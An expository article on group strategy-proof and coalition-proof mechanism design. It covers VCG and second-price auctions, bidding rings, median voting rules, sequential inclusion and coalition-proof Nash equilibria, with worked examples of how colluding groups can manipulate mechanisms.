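# Group strategy-proof and coalition-proof mechanism design

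## What does it mean for a mechanism to withstand a group?

Mechanism design, a field of economics and computer science, studies rules for collective decisions when the participants know things the decision-maker does not. An auctioneer does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder, and a town council does not know how much each resident wants a new bridge. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns the participants' reports into an outcome and, where there is money, into payments. A participant's *type* is their private information, usually a preference ranking or a value for a good. The mechanisms in this section ask each participant to report their type, which they may misreport.

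Many mechanisms ensure that no participant can gain by lying alone. Group strategy-proof mechanisms must also ensure that participants can't gain by coordinating their false reports. Such collusion is an old, practical concern. Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, drew on interviews with members of bidding rings and with the auctioneers who fight them. They mention a retired auctioneer who had never attended an auction without a ring in 40 years of work.

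### Protection against a single liar

Let t be the list of everyone's true types, and let f(t) be the outcome, including payments, that the mechanism f selects when everyone reports truthfully. Let uᵢ(x) measure how good outcome x is for participant i, given i's true type. The mechanism is *strategy-proof* if uᵢ(f(t)) ≥ uᵢ(f(t′)) for every participant i and for all lists t and t′ that differ only in i's entry. Because this must hold for every t, the other entries can stand for anything the others might report, true or false. Truthful reporting is then a *dominant strategy*, one that is best whatever the others do. A *Nash equilibrium*, which is a weaker condition, is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by switching while the others keep theirs.

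The standard example is the *second-price auction*, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, a winner who bids 10 pays 8 because the highest losing bid is 8. A bidder's own bid determines whether they win, but not the price they pay. Bidding above their value therefore adds wins only at prices above that value, and bidding below it loses only wins that would have been profitable. Bidders don't need to spend time or money guessing what rivals will do, which Ausubel and Milgrom count among the design's main attractions.

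The *VCG mechanism*, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, extends the idea to any decision with payments. Each participant reports a value for every possible outcome. The mechanism picks the outcome x* with the highest reported total and charges each participant the loss that their presence causes the others. To find that loss for participant i, take the best total that the others' reports could reach if i were absent, call it Hᵢ, and subtract the total that the others report for x*. Participant i is left with

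(i's true value for x*) + (the others' reported total for x*) − Hᵢ.

Participant i's report cannot change Hᵢ, so i wants the sum of the first two terms to be as large as possible, and the mechanism maximises that sum when i tells the truth. With a single item for sale, the formula reduces to the second-price auction, because the winner's presence reduces the others' total value by the second-highest value. A participant whose report changes the decision is *pivotal*, and only pivotal participants pay.

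Manipulation is much harder to prevent in votes without money. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite two years later proved that if voters may hold any ranking and at least three alternatives can win, every voting rule that doesn't use chance either can be manipulated by a single voter or is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter always gets a top choice. A non-dictatorial rule of this kind can therefore withstand groups only in settings that limit the rankings voters can hold.

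### What a group can do that one liar cannot

Suppose the members of a group C can coordinate their reports but cannot help one another in any other way, and each joins only if they gain personally. A mechanism is *weakly group strategy-proof* if no such agreement can make every member better off. Formally, there is no group C and no pair of lists t and t′, differing only in the entries of C's members, such that uᵢ(f(t′)) > uᵢ(f(t)) for every i in C.

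People also help others when they gain nothing themselves, out of friendship or in the hope of a later favour. A mechanism is *strongly group strategy-proof* if it also withstands groups that include such indifferent helpers. That is, there are no C, t and t′ as above such that uᵢ(f(t′)) ≥ uᵢ(f(t)) for every member of C and uᵢ(f(t′)) > uᵢ(f(t)) for at least one.

More manipulations become profitable when a group's members can make side payments, which are transfers of money outside the mechanism. A member who gains 5 can compensate one who loses 3, so the group profits whenever its total payoff rises, however unevenly the mechanism spreads the gain. *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* (Hagen, 2023) studies a buyer who wants many identical units from several suppliers. It distinguishes "weak cartels", which only coordinate their reports, from "strong cartels", which also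 transfer money or goods among themselves afterwards. Hagen's practical reason for the distinction is that antitrust authorities can detect side deals relatively easily, so a cartel may choose to do without them.

A mechanism that withstands groups with side payments also withstands groups with indifferent helpers, and any mechanism that withstands groups with indifferent helpers is weakly group strategy-proof. Weak group strategy-proofness implies strategy-proofness, because a group may have only one member. None of the converses holds in general.

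How much the indifferent helper matters depends on the setting. In a vote where everyone strictly ranks the alternatives, a joint lie that changes the winner leaves each member better or worse off, so nobody is indifferent and the weak and strong properties coincide. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017), in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*, largely drop the distinction for this reason, but they warn that it becomes essential with private goods. A losing bidder, for instance, does not care what the winner pays. The two properties can differ widely under *dichotomous* preferences, which make indifference common because they sort items only into acceptable and unacceptable. *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (2020) cites a theorem by Bogomolnaia and Moulin that when participants have such preferences and want one item each, no deterministic,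 strongly group strategy-proof rule can guarantee a Pareto optimal allocation, one where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Yet one of the mechanisms in the same paper is weakly group strategy-proof when each participant's value is the number of acceptable items received.

Terminology varies between papers, so readers should check which property an author means. *A complete characterization of group-strategyproof mechanisms of cost-sharing* (2010) uses "group-strategyproof" without a qualifier for the strong property and treats the weak one as a later relaxation, and Hagen does the same. *Strong Observable Substitutability and the Cumulative Offer Mechanism* (2026), on matching, notes that there are two standard definitions and adopts the weaker. Others call the weak property "coalitional strategy-proofness".

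### Truth-telling as a strong Nash equilibrium

The exact counterpart of weak group strategy-proofness in game theory is *strong Nash equilibrium*. This is a set of strategies from which no group of players can deviate so that all its members gain, while the players outside the group keep to their strategies. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (1959, reprinted in 2025). He was looking for the steady states of a game that the same players repeat forever. In *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960), he explains that players would tend to move away from any point that a coalition could improve on.

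For any fixed profile of true types t, the mechanism defines a game in which a strategy is a report and each player judges the outcome by their true type. Truth-telling is a strong Nash equilibrium of this game exactly when no group C has a joint false report that makes all its members strictly better off while everybody else reports truthfully. A mechanism is weakly group strategy-proof if no such group exists at any t, so weak group strategy-proofness is equivalent to truth-telling being a strong Nash equilibrium at every t.

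Requiring truth-telling to be an equilibrium at every list t is equivalent to requiring strategy-proofness, even though an equilibrium assumes that the outsiders are honest and strategy-proofness must hold whatever they report. If the outsiders lie, their reports are their true types in some other list, and the members of C face the same choices and payoffs in both cases because they care only about the outcome and their own types. For groups of one, the same argument shows that strategy-proofness means truth-telling is a Nash equilibrium at every profile.

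Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2006), in *On the Equivalence of Coalitional and Individual Strategy-Proofness Properties*, state this link and stress how demanding it is. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium in dominant strategies but not a strong Nash equilibrium. A strategy-proof mechanism can have the same defect, since a group may all prefer the result of lying together even though honesty is each member's best individual choice. Le Breton and Zaporozhets add that a failure of this test should be interpreted with some caution, because the conspirators may be tempted to betray one another. *Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium* is a weaker notion that counts only the joint deviations that are themselves safe against further deviations by subgroups.

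### A discount at the second-price auction

Ann, Ben and Cleo bid for a painting that is worth 10 to Ann, 8 to Ben and 3 to Cleo. If all three bid their values, Ann wins, pays 8 and is 2 better off. Ben gets nothing and pays nothing.

If Ben bids 0 instead, Ann still wins, but the second-highest bid is now Cleo's, so the price falls from 8 to 3 and Ann's gain rises from 2 to 7. Ben is no worse off, since he would not have won anyway, so the auction is not strongly group strategy-proof.

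This auction is weakly group strategy-proof. An honest bidder's payoff is never below zero, so a member of a group can gain strictly only by ending up with a payoff above zero. Only the winner can do that, so a group whose members all gain strictly would have to be a single bidder. Strategy-proofness already means that a single bidder cannot gain by lying.

This protection is weak because it depends entirely on Ben having no reason to help, and Ann can give him one. If she pays him 2 to bid low, she is left with 5 instead of 2, and he gets 2 instead of nothing. Any payment between 0 and 5 leaves both better off.

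Graham and Marshall point out that a ring gains only if it contains the two bidders with the highest values. Ann would gain nothing by buying off Cleo, because Ben's bid would keep the price at 8. If all three joined the ring and there were no minimum price, Ann would pay nothing. In Graham and Marshall's model, each member's expected payoff rises with the size of the ring, and so does the seller's optimal minimum price.

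The example also assumes that Ann and Ben know each other's values. If they do not, Ben takes a risk by bidding 0, since he may be the one who values the painting most. Graham and Marshall describe an arrangement that avoids this problem. An outside organiser pays every ring member a fixed sum in advance and asks each for a sealed bid. Only the member with the highest of these bids competes seriously at the real auction. If that member wins, he or she pays the auctioneer the auction price and, if the second-highest bid inside the ring was above that price, pays the organiser the difference. Ann would pay 3 to the auctioneer and 5 to the organiser. This totals 8, the same as under honest bidding, but she and Ben both keep the advance, which the organiser sets to break even on average. The ring has in effect run its own second-price auction, so its members have the same reason to bid honestly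 within the ring that the seller had hoped they would have in the real auction.

According to Kudva and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information*, a seller who wants to rule out collusion entirely is essentially limited to posted prices, which cannot guarantee even approximate efficiency.

### A project that its supporters get for free

The VCG mechanism can fail even when the group's members exchange no money and each insists on gaining. Suppose Dora, Emil and Felix use it to decide on a building project. After subtracting each person's share of the building cost, the project is worth +10 to Dora, +10 to Emil and −50 to Felix. Honest reports add up to −30, so the mechanism rejects the project. Felix is pivotal and pays 20, the total value that Dora and Emil lose because of him. Dora and Emil pay nothing and get nothing.

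Dora cannot profitably change this alone. If Emil reports honestly, she would have to report more than 40 to get the project built. She would then be pivotal and would pay 40, Emil and Felix's combined net loss, for a project worth 10 to her.

If Dora and Emil instead each report +60, the total is 60 + 60 − 50 = 70, and the mechanism builds the project. Without Dora, Emil's 60 would still outweigh Felix's 50 and the project would go ahead, so she is not pivotal and pays nothing. The same holds for Emil. Dora and Emil each gain 10, Felix loses 50 without compensation, and the project reduces total value by 30. Both liars are strictly better off, so the mechanism is not even weakly group strategy-proof.

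The trick works because each lie hides the harm done by the other. The payment rule charges Dora for the effect of her report, taking Emil's report as given, and Emil's inflated report makes hers appear to do no harm.

The joint lie requires some knowledge of Felix. Had his loss been 100, the same two reports would still have carried the project, but each supporter would have been pivotal and would have paid 40 for a benefit of 10. A group that lies may therefore need quite a lot of information about others, while an honest participant needs none. This difference doesn't matter under the formal definition. The property fails if a joint lie is profitable at even one profile, whether or not the group could recognize that profile in practice.

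Auctions of several items have the same weakness. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, a seller offers two radio spectrum licences. One bidder wants only the pair and values it at $2 billion, and two smaller bidders each value a single licence at $0.5 billion. If everyone bids honestly, the large bidder wins the pair. If each small bidder instead bids $2 billion for one licence, they win both, and each pays zero because the other's bid alone matches the large bidder's. A single bidder could do the same by registering under two names, if the auctioneer cannot tell who is behind them.

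Ausubel and Milgrom attribute the problem to the large bidder's all-or-nothing demand. If that bidder valued each licence separately at $1 billion, the same two inflated bids would win, but each winner would pay $1 billion for a licence it values at half that. More generally, when every bidder treats the items as substitutes, losing bidders can never profit from a joint lie of this kind. Ann and Ben's deal is still possible in that case, because it requires only one item and a winner who wants to pay less.

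As Ausubel and Milgrom recount, Green and Laffont and, separately, Holmström proved in 1979 that under weak assumptions VCG is the only mechanism of its type that makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy, always chooses the outcome with the highest total value and takes no money from losing bidders. A seller who wants all three properties therefore cannot prevent joint lies in such auctions by changing the payment rule.

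## When does protection against one liar also protect against groups?

The VCG mechanism is strategy-proof, yet the two supporters of a building project can manipulate it by lying together. Whether other strategy-proof rules share this weakness depends largely on the *domain*, the set of preferences that participants may hold. On some domains, every strategy-proof rule is also group strategy-proof. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010) gave general conditions for this in *Individual versus group strategy-proofness*. Their theorem and most others on voting concern weak group strategy-proofness, which rules out only joint lies from which every member of the group strictly gains.

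### The median vote

Five neighbours on a long street must choose where to put a bus stop, and their favourite spots are house numbers 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90. Their preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each has one favourite point, the peak, and prefers the nearer of any two points on the same side of it. The median rule puts the stop at the middle one of the five reported peaks, which is 40.

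Suppose a group wants to move the stop up the street from 40 to, say, 50. Anyone whose peak is 40 or lower prefers 40 to 50, so only the neighbours at 70 and 90 would join. Whatever those two report, three votes remain at 40 or below, so the median cannot rise. Raising it would require a false report from one of the other three, who don't want it raised. The same argument in reverse rules out a move down the street.

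The average of the reported peaks does not provide this protection. It is 46 here, but the neighbour whose peak is 90 can raise it to 68 by reporting 200.

Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median rule belongs to a larger family. With n voters, the designer adds n − 1 fixed votes and takes the median of all 2n − 1. In Barberà and colleagues' version, a rule for single-peaked preferences has this form if and only if it is strategy-proof, treats all voters alike and can select every point. For the five neighbours, two fixed votes at each end of the street give the ordinary median, and four at the lower end select the lowest peak. Four fixed votes at number 30 keep the stop there unless all five neighbours want it on the same side of 30. Barberà notes in *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives* that with n + 1 fixed votes, the formula also covers rules that cannot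 select every point. Because the fixed votes never change, the argument about groups applies to the whole family.

### Sequential inclusion

The condition that Barberà, Berga and Moreno found, *sequential inclusion*, explains why the median rule is not a lucky case. Take a list of true preferences and two alternatives, y and z. It helps to think of z as the honest outcome and y as the outcome that a group could reach by lying. Let S be the set of people who strictly prefer y to z. For each i in S, define two sets:

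- Lᵢ(z) contains every alternative that i likes no better than z, including z itself.
- L̄ᵢ(y) contains every alternative that i likes strictly less than y.

Write i ≿ j if Lᵢ(z) ⊆ L̄ⱼ(y), which means that every alternative that i finds no better than z is worse than y for j. The preferences satisfy sequential inclusion if, for every pair y and z, this relation on S is complete and acyclic. It is complete if i ≿ j or j ≿ i (or both) for any two members of S. It is acyclic if S contains no loop in which each member has the relation to the next but the next does not have it in return. When both conditions hold, we can line up the members of any group within S so that each has the relation ≿ to everyone further back.

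The theorem states that if every list of preferences in a domain satisfies sequential inclusion, every strategy-proof rule on that domain is group strategy-proof. To see why, suppose that honest reports lead to z, that a group's joint lie leads to y, and that all members strictly prefer y. Let the members switch from the truth to their part of the lie one at a time:

1. Line up the members for the pair y and z, and let the first, i, switch alone. Call the new outcome z′. Since the rule is strategy-proof, i has not gained, so z′ lies in Lᵢ(z).
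2. Because i ≿ j for every other member j, they all rank z′ strictly below y. The members who are still honest therefore still want to reach y.
3. Line up these honest members afresh for the pair y and z′, let the first of them switch, and continue in the same way.
4. Eventually one honest member remains, who strictly prefers y to the current outcome. When this member switches, the joint lie is complete and the outcome is y. The last member has thus gained by lying alone, which contradicts strategy-proofness.

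*Group strategy-proof social choice functions* (Barberà, 2008) checks the condition for single-peaked preferences. Let y lie to the left of z. Anyone who prefers y to z must have a peak to the left of z, so Lᵢ(z) consists of z, everything to its right, and possibly a stretch at the far left that stops short of y. Only the length of that stretch differs from person to person, so the sets are nested, and the person with the smallest set goes first.

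The condition also holds for *single-dipped* preferences, where each person has one worst point and likes others better the further they are from it, as with the site of a waste plant. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) studies projects that attract both kinds of preference. Every strategy-proof rule for these mixtures first uses the reported peaks to narrow the choice to one point or two neighbouring ones. If two remain, the rule uses both the peaks and the dips to choose between them. All these rules are also group strategy-proof.

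When there are at most three alternatives, the condition holds for all preferences. Call the third alternative x. For people who rank x above z, the set Lᵢ(z) contains only z, which everyone in S ranks below y, so these people can go at the front of the line. Everyone else in S ranks both z and x below y and can go at the back. Rao, Basile and Rao (2021) reach the same conclusion by induction on the number of voters in *On the relation between Preference Reversal and Strategy-Proofness*. They prove that if new reports move a strategy-proof rule with at most three possible outcomes from a to b, at least one voter whose report changed had ranked a at least as high as b. Any group that brought about the change would include such a voter, so its members cannot all gain.

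Sequential inclusion is a condition on each list of preferences separately, so it still holds when a designer learns that some preferences are impossible and removes them from the domain. Barberà also proves a partial converse. If every strategy-proof rule is group strategy-proof on a domain and on every smaller domain within it, the domain must satisfy sequential inclusion. A weaker version of the condition, which forbids only loops of up to k members, protects against groups of up to k. This can be useful because large groups are harder to coordinate.

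### A vote that elects everyone

Gina, Hugo and Iris are choosing new members for a club from three candidates, A, B and C. Each voter can vote for any number of candidates, and every candidate with at least two votes joins. Gina likes A and B, Hugo likes B and C, and Iris likes A and C. Each voter gains 1 for every candidate they like who joins and loses 3 if the one they dislike joins.

These preferences are *separable*, meaning that adding a candidate a voter likes improves any list of winners for that voter, and adding one the voter dislikes makes it worse. Votes for each candidate are counted separately, so nobody can do better alone than by voting for exactly the candidates they like, and the rule is strategy-proof. But if everyone votes honestly, each candidate gets two votes and all three join. Every voter then gets a payoff of 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. They would all prefer to elect nobody,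 which they can do by casting no votes.

Barberà and colleagues use an election of this kind to show that a strategy-proof rule can produce an outcome that everybody wants to leave. The argument for sequential inclusion breaks down at its second step, as becomes clear when the voters withdraw their votes one at a time:

| Who has withdrawn | Winners | Gina | Hugo | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A, B, C | −1 | −1 | −1 |
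| Gina | C | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gina and Hugo | nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Gina withdraws, she loses 2, and Hugo and Iris prefer the new outcome to the empty list the group was aiming for. Hugo then withdraws and loses 1, but he had already gained 2 from Gina's withdrawal, and she gains 3 from his. Iris's withdrawal changes nothing, and she ends up ahead because of the other two. All three finish better off than they began, yet no one gains from their own withdrawal, so no individual manipulation ever appears. The relation in the condition is not complete here. Gina finds "C alone" worse than electing all three, while Hugo prefers it to electing nobody, so Gina does not have the relation to Hugo. Hugo does not have it to Gina either, for the same reason with "A alone".

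Smaller groups can also trade votes. If Gina drops A and Hugo drops C, only B wins. Gina and Hugo then get 1 each, but Iris is worse off, with −3.

Barberà gives an even smaller example with two voters, two candidates and a quota of one vote. Each voter likes a different candidate but would rather have neither than both. Honest votes elect both, so the voters would both be better off if neither voted for anyone. There are four possible outcomes (neither, either one, or both), and the theorem for three alternatives shows that no example can have fewer.

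A quota of two among three voters is a majority vote on each candidate, which is the median rule applied to three yes-or-no questions. No group could profit by lying if only one of these questions were being decided, but a group can profit when several are decided at once, because its members can concede questions they care less about in return for winning ones they care more about.

Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, considers groups that choose an interval, such as the start and end of an event. Each participant has an ideal interval and benefits whenever one endpoint moves toward its ideal position without passing it, and the other does the same or stays where it is. The rules use only the reported ideal intervals. Many are strategy-proof, including the rule that takes the median of the starts and the median of the ends. With an odd number of participants, this median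 rule is the only one that is strategy-proof, treats everyone alike and is *efficient*, meaning that no other interval would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. With an even number, no rule has all three properties.

Groups can still manipulate the median rule. Suppose three colleagues would ideally hold an event from 8 to 17, from 10 to 19 and from 12 to 15 o'clock. The medians give 10 to 17. The first colleague cares twice as much about the start as about the end, and the second twice as much about the end as about the start. If both report 8 to 19, the event runs from 8 to 19. The first gets the ideal start but an end two hours too late, and the second gets the ideal end but a start two hours too early. Both are better off than under the original outcome, and the third is worse off. Efficiency rules out deals that benefit everyone, but it still allows two people to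 make a deal that harms a third.

Yu proves that only two kinds of rule are group strategy-proof here. One fixes an endpoint in advance, which reduces the problem to one on a line. The other depends on only one participant's report. With two or more participants, no group strategy-proof rule is both efficient and impartial between them.

### When there are enough preferences

Le Breton and Zaporozhets reach the same equivalence by requiring the domain to contain enough preferences, whereas sequential inclusion excludes awkward combinations of them. They assume that all voters draw on the same set of admissible rankings. This set is *rich* if it meets the following condition. Whenever an admissible ranking puts y above z, and y is the sole favourite in at least one admissible ranking, the set also contains a ranking in which y is the sole favourite and z is strictly above every other alternative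 that the original ranking put level with or below z. We call this a bridge ranking from z to y.

A strategy-proof rule is group strategy-proof if the domain is rich and each of the rule's possible outcomes could be somebody's sole favourite. Suppose again that honest reports give z and that a joint lie gives y, which all members prefer. If we replace the members' honest reports with their bridge rankings one at a time, the outcome stays at z. If one member's replacement changed the outcome to some w, that member's true ranking would have to put z at least as high as w, because the rule is strategy-proof. The bridge ranking would then put z strictly above w, so someone who truly held the bridge ranking could gain by reporting the original one, which strategy-proofness rules out.

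Now we start from the joint lie and replace the false reports, one at a time, with the same bridge rankings. The outcome stays at y, because each member could secure y with the false report and y is the sole favourite in the bridge ranking. The two series of replacements end in the same list of reports, but one gives z and the other gives y. A rule gives only one outcome for each list of reports, so the profitable joint lie cannot exist.

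Separable preferences fail this test too. In the club election, a bridge ranking for Gina from "all three" to "nobody" would have to put "nobody" first and keep "all three" above "C alone". With separable preferences, ranking "nobody" first means she dislikes every candidate, so "all three" is her worst outcome and can't be above "C alone".

The domain of all possible rankings is rich, but by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, its strategy-proof rules with three or more possible outcomes are dictatorial. A dictatorial rule resists groups because it ignores everyone but the dictator. Le Breton and Zaporozhets give a less obvious example, in which voters divide a fixed budget among public goods. With three or more goods and their standard assumptions about preferences, the domain is rich, and every strategy-proof rule that can select any division is dictatorial. With two goods, the choice reduces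 to a point on a line, preferences are single-peaked, and the median rule is available. The value of an equivalence theorem therefore depends on which strategy-proof rules the domain allows.

Single-peaked preferences satisfy both richness and sequential inclusion, but other domains can satisfy one without the other. Removing rankings from a domain can destroy richness but never sequential inclusion. The set of all rankings is rich but generally violates sequential inclusion. Barberà covers such large domains with *indirect sequential inclusion*, which allows certain changes to the group's rankings, similar to bridge rankings, before testing for sequential inclusion.

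### Private goods and bossy participants

When a rule hands out private goods, such as rooms or jobs, people usually care only about what they receive themselves. A rule is *non-bossy* if a person who changes their report cannot change anyone else's allotment without also changing their own. The second-price auction is bossy, since Ben's low bid cut Ann's price but changed nothing for him.

Pycia and Ünver (2021) prove that strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together are equivalent to group strategy-proofness for rules that choose among discrete alternatives on a domain with a rich supply of preferences. For private goods, this is the strong form of group strategy-proofness, which also rules out group lies that help some members and leave others indifferent. It is easy to see why this form implies non-bossiness when everyone strictly ranks their own possible allotments. Suppose i can change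 j's allotment by changing reports, while i's own allotment stays the same. Then j strictly prefers one of the two results. If i's true report leads to the one j likes less, i can help j by lying and still receive the same allotment.

The proof of the other direction uses the same kind of intermediate reports as the proof for rich domains. Suppose a joint lie gives some members better allotments and leaves the rest with the same ones. Let each member report a ranking that puts the allotment from the lie first and the honest one second, or that allotment first if the two are the same. If members switch to these rankings one at a time from their honest reports, strategy-proofness ensures that the member who switches keeps the honest allotment, and non-bossiness ensures that nobody else's changes. If they switch from the lie instead, each switch preserves the allotments that the lie produced.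 The same reports would again have to lead to two different results, which is impossible.

Pycia and Ünver show that both sides of the equivalence also amount to *Maskin monotonicity*. This condition requires a rule that selects x to keep selecting x if people's rankings change only in x's favour, meaning that every alternative that was no better than x for a person is still no better than x for that person. A designer can check this without considering groups or lies. It also shortens the bridge argument, because moving to the bridge rankings from either the honest reports or the lie changes rankings only in favour of the outcome already selected.

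Weak group strategy-proofness does not require non-bossiness. The second-price auction is bossy, yet no group can misreport in a way that makes every member better off. Of the rules discussed in later sections, top trading cycles is non-bossy, while deferred acceptance is bossy but weakly group strategy-proof for the side that makes the offers. To explain such cases, Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2016), in *Group Strategy-Proofness in private good economies*, looked for a structure common to matching, division, cost sharing, house allocation and auctions. They prove that strategy-proofness implies weak group strategy-proofness under three conditions, which already appear in the 2015 working paper of the same title. *Richness* again concerns which preferences the domain includes. *Joint monotonicity* restricts how the outcome may change when several participants together change their reports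 in its favour. *Respectfulness* is a limited form of non-bossiness that restricts how certain changes of report may affect others when they do not affect the person making them.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A later talk at the University of Lausanne, *Group-Strategy-Proofness In Private-Good Economies*, presented different conditions based on a new interpretation of bossiness. The new conditions cover all the rules considered in the 2016 paper and a well-known family of generalised priority rules that the earlier conditions miss.

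### Rules that are obviously safe

The way a mechanism is run can also guarantee protection against groups, without restricting preferences. Shengwu Li introduced *obvious strategy-proofness* in 2017 for people who find it hard to reason through everything others might do. Participants make their choices over time. At any point where someone might first depart from honest play, the worst result that could follow from staying honest must be at least as good as the best that could follow from departing. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if some game of this kind produces its outcomes.

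An auction in which the price rises until only one bidder remains passes this test. A bidder who values the painting at 8 gets nothing by leaving at 5 and can do no worse by staying until the price reaches 8. The sealed-bid second-price auction has the same outcome when everyone bids honestly, but it fails the test because an honest bid of 8 may lose and gain nothing, while a bid of 20 might win at a price of zero.

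Li proved that every obviously strategy-proof rule is weakly group strategy-proof. If a group departs from honest play, some member must depart first. Until then, everything has happened just as it would have under honesty, so the honest outcome is still possible if this member stays honest, while the group's outcome is possible if the member departs. Under an obviously strategy-proof rule, the worst possible outcome of staying honest is at least as good for the member as the best possible outcome of departing, so the member does not gain by joining the group.

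Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2025), in *Group Obvious Strategy-proofness*, show that a stricter test, which compares joint plans directly, excludes no additional rules. Someone deciding alone must allow for anything the others might do, while a group member knows what the partners intend and so compares results from a narrower range. Any comparison that holds across the wider range also holds across the narrower one.

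The guarantee extends only to the weak property, and Ann can still pay Ben to leave the rising-price auction early. Many rules that do resist groups also fail Li's test, including the median of three votes. It fails because the first voter with a real choice could do worse by answering honestly than by lying, since the other two might agree on the point this voter likes least after an honest answer and on the voter's favourite after a lie.

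## Which joint deviations would hold together?

A strong Nash equilibrium must withstand every joint deviation that would benefit a group, including those that the group's members would abandon at once. *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) illustrates the problem with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In each cell, the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

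| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Mutual defection is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because both players would gain if they switched to cooperation together. In every other outcome, at least one player gains by switching to defection, so the game has no strong Nash equilibrium.

But if nobody can enforce an agreement to cooperate, the players have little reason to keep it, because each could get a payoff of 2 by breaking it. Moreno and Wooders argue that such an agreement should therefore not rule out mutual defection as an equilibrium. People who plan to lie to a mechanism together face the same problem, since they can rarely enforce their agreement in court.

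### Agreements that enforce themselves

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, considered players who can talk freely before a game but cannot make binding commitments. Their solution, *coalition-proof Nash equilibrium*, has a recursive definition:

1. With one player, a strategy is coalition-proof if it gives that player the highest possible payoff.
2. With two players, a pair of strategies is *self-enforcing* if neither player can gain by switching alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. It is coalition-proof if, in addition, no other self-enforcing pair gives both players strictly more.
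3. With n players, take any group smaller than the whole and let everyone outside it keep to their strategies. The members then face a smaller game among themselves, for which the earlier steps have already settled the definition. A profile is self-enforcing if each such group's part of it is coalition-proof in the group's smaller game. It is coalition-proof if, in addition, no other self-enforcing profile gives all n players strictly more.

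In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and hence the only self-enforcing pair of strategies. It is therefore coalition-proof, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation.

Some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium either. In an example from Moreno and Wooders, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three choices match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise player 3 wins two pennies and the others lose one each. In one Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 choose heads and player 3 chooses tails. Players 1 and 2 can switch to tails together, which gives them their best possible result, so neither would switch back. They have a similar profitable joint deviation from each of the other Nash equilibria.

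Moreno and Wooders find a stable agreement in this game by letting players coordinate their random choices. Players 1 and 2 follow the same coin toss, which player 3 cannot see, and player 3 chooses at random. All three break even on average, and no group can improve on this. However, *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) proves that when players decide whether to follow a joint random plan before learning their own parts in it, a coalition-proof plan may not exist even with three players.

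Honest reporting is already a Nash equilibrium in a strategy-proof mechanism, so the only remaining question is whether any group could agree on a lie that its members would stick to.

### The pact to elect nobody

In the club election of the previous section, where a candidate needs two votes to win, Gina likes A and B, Hugo likes B and C, and Iris likes A and C. If they vote honestly, all three candidates win and each voter gets a payoff of −1, while a pact to vote for nobody gives each of them 0.

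No voter can profitably break this pact alone, because one vote is not enough to elect a candidate. But Gina and Hugo both like B. If they return to their honest ballots while Iris still votes for nobody, B gets two votes and A and C get one each. Only B wins, which gives Gina and Hugo 1 each and Iris −3. This deviation is itself stable, because neither Gina nor Hugo can do better alone than by voting honestly, and no other set of winners would be better for both of them. The pact is therefore not self-enforcing.

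The voters cannot fix it by casting a few harmless votes. Each candidate has two supporters, so if anyone voted for a candidate, another voter who likes that candidate could add the second vote and gain 1.

Every profitable deal between two voters also fails, because at least one of them can gain by breaking it. Suppose Iris votes honestly, and Gina drops A while Hugo drops C, so that only B wins. If Gina then votes for A again, A wins too, because Iris is also voting for it, and Gina's payoff rises from 1 to 2.

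Honest voting is not a strong Nash equilibrium in this election, because the three voters can all gain by voting for nobody. It is still a coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, because whenever a joint lie would benefit a group, some members of the group would have a reason to abandon it.

Peleg and Sudhölter (1999), in *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness*, proved that honest voting is coalition-proof under every quota and, more generally, under every rule that decides several questions at once by taking a generalised median on each. Preferences must be single-peaked in several dimensions, meaning that a voter always benefits when the outcome on one question moves closer to their favourite point.

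To see why, suppose that all voters agree on a joint lie whose result they all prefer to the honest one. The lie must have moved the result on at least one question, which requires some voters to vote against their own wishes on that question. If these voters return to the truth on it one at a time, starting with those whose favourite points are furthest from the new result, then at some stage the result moves back and everyone who has switched so far is better off. Some group can therefore gain by departing from the lie. Peleg and Sudhölter take the smallest such group and show that its members all gain if they vote honestly on every question. This group cannot include everyone, since all voters prefer the lie's result to the honest one. The theorem for smaller electorates then implies that the group's return to honesty is itself coalition-proof, so the original lie was not self-enforcing.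 Gina and Hugo's return to their honest ballots is an example.

### Immunity to credible deviations

A simpler test considers only whether a single member would leave. *Immunity to credible deviations from the truth* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2017) calls a profitable joint lie *credible* if no member of the group can gain by changing only their own report. A credible lie is therefore a Nash equilibrium among the members. A rule is *immune to credible deviations* if no group ever has a credible profitable lie. This property falls between individual and group strategy-proofness, and in this setting it is equivalent to a strong form of coalition-proofness that Peleg and Sudhölter had defined earlier.

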